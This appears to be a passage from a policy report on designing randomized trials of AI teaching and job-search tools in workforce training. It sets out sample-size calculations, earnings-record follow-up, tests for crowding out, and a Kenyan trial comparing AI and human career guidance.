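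### From the lottery to the earnings records

Program staff should screen applicants as they normally would. Everyone who qualifies should then answer a short survey and let the researchers look up their earnings. Once they have done both, a computer should run the lottery for access to the tool, and no one should get a login before the lottery. A study of the Per Scholas tutor that began with the people who logged in would have left out the nearly half who never opened it. The main result has to be the effect per person offered the tool.

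When a tool changes what an instructor does or spreads easily between classmates, researchers have to assign whole classes, rather than individuals, by lottery. This requires more people because classmates tend to have similar outcomes. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in earnings that lies between classes. With 19 people in a class and 5 percent of the variation between classes, the trial needs 1.9 times as many people.

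Administrative earnings records are the best way to follow people, because participants don't have to answer a survey years later. Chetty and colleagues matched about 97 percent of the people in their program files to federal tax records and counted anyone without reported wages as earning nothing. The main gap in these records is self-employment income, which matters if a course trains people for freelance work.

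The records should cover at least two years after enrollment. Chetty and colleagues skip the first year, when many people are still in class, and average the next four. Five years would be better, since Project QUEST's participants were behind for the first two years and Job Corps's average gain disappeared after the fourth.

The trial should measure costs with the same care. In the WIA trial, Mathematica Policy Research kept separate accounts for participants, taxpayers and society. The extra tax on a trainee's new wages is a loss to the trainee and a gain to the government, so it cancels out for society. Mathematica left out childcare and travel. A trial of AI teaching should count those, the time staff spend persuading people to use the tool, and the cost of keeping lessons up to date. If software frees up ten hours of a counselor's week, the program saves money only by hiring fewer counselors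 or giving them other useful work.

### How many people?

The standard formula for the number of people in each group is n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², where δ is the true average gain in yearly earnings and σ is the standard deviation of yearly earnings. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of δ. With a standard deviation of $20,000, the formula gives these numbers.

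| True gain per person offered | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | About 250 |
| $1,000 | About 6,270 |
| $500 | About 25,100 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of people a trial needs to detect it. If a tool raises its users' pay by $1,000 but half the people offered it never log in, the average gain is $500 and the trial needs 50,000 people.

The $20,000 standard deviation is a reasonable assumption. Chetty and colleagues give a standard error of $891 for the earnings gain in Year Up's large trial. With about 2,500 people, that implies a standard deviation of roughly $22,000, which would raise the required sample from 6,270 to about 7,600. Researchers can reduce the required sample by adjusting for what people earned before the trial. If past earnings explained 30 percent of the variation, 6,270 would fall to about 4,400.

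Few trials have come close to this size. Across the 37 trials of training and employment programs that Chetty and colleagues collected, the typical standard error was $2,126. A trial with that standard error would reliably detect only gains of at least about $6,000 a year, which is 2.8 (1.96 plus 0.84) times the standard error and six times the average gain from an offer of training. Even the WIA trial, with more than 35,000 people, interviewed only about 1,600 in each group. Mathematica calculated that the WIA survey could reliably detect an effect of training money on earnings only if the effect was at least about $7,500 over 30 months, or $3,000 a year.

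A trial of whether AI can replace staff needs many participants, because a small one will often find no significant difference between an AI tutor and an instructor even if the AI is much worse. Researchers have to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then enroll enough people to rule out anything larger. Suppose a program raises pay by $5,000 and its funders would give up at most $1,250 of that for a cheaper version. The same formula gives about 4,000 people in each group. For an ordinary program that raises pay by $1,000, ruling out a loss of more than $500 would take 25,100 in each group, so testing replacement is practical only in programs that already work well.

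### Testing for crowding out

A lottery among individuals can't show whether winners took jobs from other people. In its cost-benefit analysis, Mathematica assumed that every increase in earnings was new output, and acknowledged that it would be overstating the benefits if that was wrong. Detecting whether winners displaced others takes a second lottery, among areas, as in the French counseling trial.

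When a trial assigns the program to whole areas, the number of areas matters more than the number of people. Suppose average earnings differ between otherwise similar areas by about $1,000, and researchers want to detect a $500 loss among people who didn't get the tool. They would need about 63 areas with the program and 63 without, however many people lived in each. A trial that large is worth the trouble for an AI coach or matching tool that a state plans to give to every jobseeker, but not for a tutor used in a few dozen classes.

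### Why most pilots can't answer the question

Pass rates are much easier to study than pay. A trial needs only about 385 people in each group to detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of learners who earn a certificate. Certificates are therefore a natural goal for a pilot with a few hundred learners and a year of funding.

The tutoring trial at Per Scholas had 2,543 learners, enough to detect a rise in certification. AIR had expected its employment and earnings results in May 2026, but they may be inconclusive when they come. If annual earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000, a trial of that size can reliably detect only a gain of about $2,200 a year or more, and the minimum is higher if classes were randomized instead of individual learners. If the tutor put three more graduates in every 100 into work, as the earlier calculation suggested, and each earned $35,000 a year,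 the average gain would be only about $1,050.

Per Scholas and AIR are running another project, Accelerating Careers Through Artificial Intelligence (ACT-AI), to test generative AI tools for job search. One tool tailors résumés, another runs practice interviews, and a third checks how well a résumé matches a job's requirements. According to AIR, the project compares five combinations of these tools and staff encouragement. All sites will then use the best combination, and a final report is due in summer 2028.

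This design is well suited to finding out which version people will use, and low use was the main problem with the tutor. It is much weaker for measuring effects on pay. AIR's *Helping People Land Better Jobs Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says the second phase will track how many people get jobs and how quickly, but it doesn't describe a lottery or a comparison group without the tools. If graduates in 2027 find work faster than those in 2025, the reason may be that employers are hiring more. Per Scholas could fix this cheaply by introducing the chosen version first at a randomly selected half of its sites and comparing them with the rest.

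### Early signals

Researchers look for early signs that a tool is failing so they don't have to wait five years to find out. The earliest is whether people use it. After its tutoring trial, Per Scholas stressed the need to set out beforehand how a tool should create value and the assumptions about learners' behavior behind that plan. If the plan depends on 20 hours of practice and the median learner has done two by the third month, the tool is already falling short of the plan.

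Job placement predicts pay better than certificates do. Chetty and colleagues estimated Year Up's effect separately for each site and year. The program raised yearly earnings by about $3,000 where it placed fewer than 31 percent of participants in full-time jobs in the target field within four months of finishing, and by about $10,200 where it placed at least 80 percent. Sites with better placement may also have had stronger applicants or local employers, so raising placement alone might not raise pay as much.

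Early gains in pay also tend to last. Across programs, the correlation between the earnings gain two years after enrollment and the average gain in years three to ten was 0.71. A two-year result is so a reasonable basis for deciding whether to expand a program, although Project QUEST would have failed a two-year test.

These signals mislead when a program improves the measure without improving what it is supposed to indicate. Most of the federal career pathways programs, for example, increased credentials without raising pay. AI adds new ways for this to happen. A tutor that drills one type of exam question could raise pass rates without making anyone better at the job, and a tool that writes applications could double the number sent without increasing hires.

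### Estimates without a control group

Chetty and colleagues also tested a way to estimate a program's effect without a control group. They trained a machine-learning model on federal tax records for people who hadn't joined the programs, then used it to predict what each participant would have earned without training, based on their work history, age, family and neighborhood. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and predicted earnings. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the results of the 37 trials, and their typical error was $2,073, slightly smaller than the error in the trials.

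This method could change how governments monitor ordinary programs, because it needs only a list of participants. (Raj Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, which uses these methods to choose training programs to invest in, so he has a stake in them.) The method is less useful for evaluating most AI tools. With an error of $2,073, it can't reliably detect a gain of $1,000, and it doesn't account for motivation, which probably affects who takes up a voluntary AI course. It also assumes that one person's training doesn't affect anyone else's pay.

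The method may be good enough to detect very large gains, though. The Digital Tutor pilot for veterans had no control group, but researchers could estimate its effect today if they had the participants' records. The estimate would probably overstate the gain because the model doesn't include aptitude scores, which were unusually high in this group. Even so, a true gain anywhere near $20,000 a year would stand out.

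### The Kenyan trial

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes a trial in coastal Kenya with a much stronger design than the typical AI pilot. It randomly assigned about 4,000 young jobseekers to four equal groups, which got advice from an AI tool called Compass, a human mentor, both, or neither. The mentors come from the same communities as the jobseekers and hold up to six half-hour sessions with each person. Compass asks people about their skills, including those from informal work, and what they want from a job. It then ranks options by how well each fits the person's preferences, multiplied by their chance of success.

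Half of the people with access to Compass get only its recommendations, and the other half also talk with the AI about planning and following through. Both halves get the same kind of recommendations, so the trial can show what the encouragement adds, which is hard to do with human counselors. Mentors don't know which of their clients had the extra conversation. Because half of all participants get Compass and half get a mentor, the whole sample helps measure the effect of each.

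Baier registered the plan for *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* in June 2026 and revised it in August, while participants were still receiving advice. According to the change log, the original main outcomes included how clearly people understood their options after about four weeks. The main outcomes are now all measured after six to nine months and include employment and earnings. This makes the trial more convincing, since people can feel much better informed without finding work.

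The revision also made the trial look more sensitive without adding participants. The smallest effect of AI it can reliably detect fell from about 0.10–0.12 standard deviations to 0.084, because the new calculation uses a one-sided test and no longer adjusts for similar results among people who share a mentor. With the usual two-sided test, the figure would be about 0.095. If the standard deviation is $20,000, a $1,000 gain is an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which a trial this size would miss more often than not. The test of whether AI and mentors work better together has even less statistical power, and Baier labels it exploratory.

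The trial is due to end in July 2027, too soon to observe lasting gains, so Baier will forecast them with a surrogate index. This method uses a separate survey that followed Kenyans for years to estimate how early outcomes such as employment predict later earnings, then applies the same relationship to the trial. The forecast is right only if the advice affects later earnings through those early outcomes alone, and if the relationship is the same for today's jobseekers. AI could change that relationship. For example, if people who applied for many jobs in the older data were unusually determined, the forecast would be too high for people who applied because an AI prompted them to.

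The results will be more relevant to career advice than to retraining, and more relevant to young people in an economy with few formal jobs than to laid-off American office workers. But the design would work elsewhere. It also compares AI with mentors while accounting for the cost of delivering each, which an agency needs to know to choose between them.

### When the software changes during the trial

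By the time a trial has followed earnings for five years, the software it tested will probably be out of date. Even in the two-year Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed how its chat window opened in the final months.

A trial should update the software but keep the offer the same, such as "an up-to-date AI tutor that withholds answers and prepares people for this exam", and record which version each person used and when. Freezing the software would give everyone the same treatment, but the tool would become outdated. Each new class should have its own lottery, so that researchers can compare it with a control group looking for work at the same time. Free chatbots improve too, so the control group in 2028 will have better ones than the control group in 2026.

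Estimates for each version of the training will be imprecise. If four versions each reach a quarter of the participants, the standard error for each version is twice that for the whole trial. Developers can choose between versions with quicker tests among people offered the training, comparing their scores on exams taken without AI, and use the full sample to estimate the effect on pay.

A newer model could produce worse results than an older one did. A more capable chatbot may explain things better, but it can also do more of the learner's work. The high school students who did worse on their exam after practicing with plain GPT-4 had a tool that did too much of the work for them.

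Training programs run entirely by people also change, so a single trial of one can go out of date. Chetty and colleagues estimate that Year Up's effect on pay rose from about $5,200 a year for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, and was about $9,100 for 2022 enrollees.

### Expanding one leading program

Roodman and Massenkoff recommend rapidly expanding a leading program for a specific group of workers and measuring the results rigorously. According to Work Shift, they single out Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas, and argue that whatever AI does to jobs, "we will not regret having learned how to best help workers adapt".

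Such an expansion is a good opportunity for a trial, because if more people apply than the program can take, a lottery is a fair way to choose among them. The trial should cover many cities, because Year Up's effects varied widely among the nine sites in its 2013–14 trial, with a standard deviation of about $7,000. In one unnamed city, the estimated gain rose from under $4,000 to over $13,000 between 2007 and 2022, while in another it stayed at around $6,800.

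If each of ten cities had 250 people offered a place and 250 in the control group, the trial could detect a $5,000 gain in each city separately. Training the 2,500 people offered a place would cost about $88 million at Year Up's full cost of about $35,000 a person, and employers would pay some of that through internship fees. RAISE US alone has raised more than $500 million.

The same trial could test AI at little extra cost. If half of the 2,500 people given places got a version in which AI did much of the teaching, researchers could rule out that the AI version cut a $5,000 gain in half, but they couldn't detect an improvement of $1,000.

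The proposal's main difficulty is speed, because relationships with employers take years to build and Year Up's gains grew over a decade. The first classes of a rushed expansion would probably do worse than later ones, so funders should continue the lottery for several years before judging the expansion. They would also need a separate test for experienced professionals, whom these programs don't serve.
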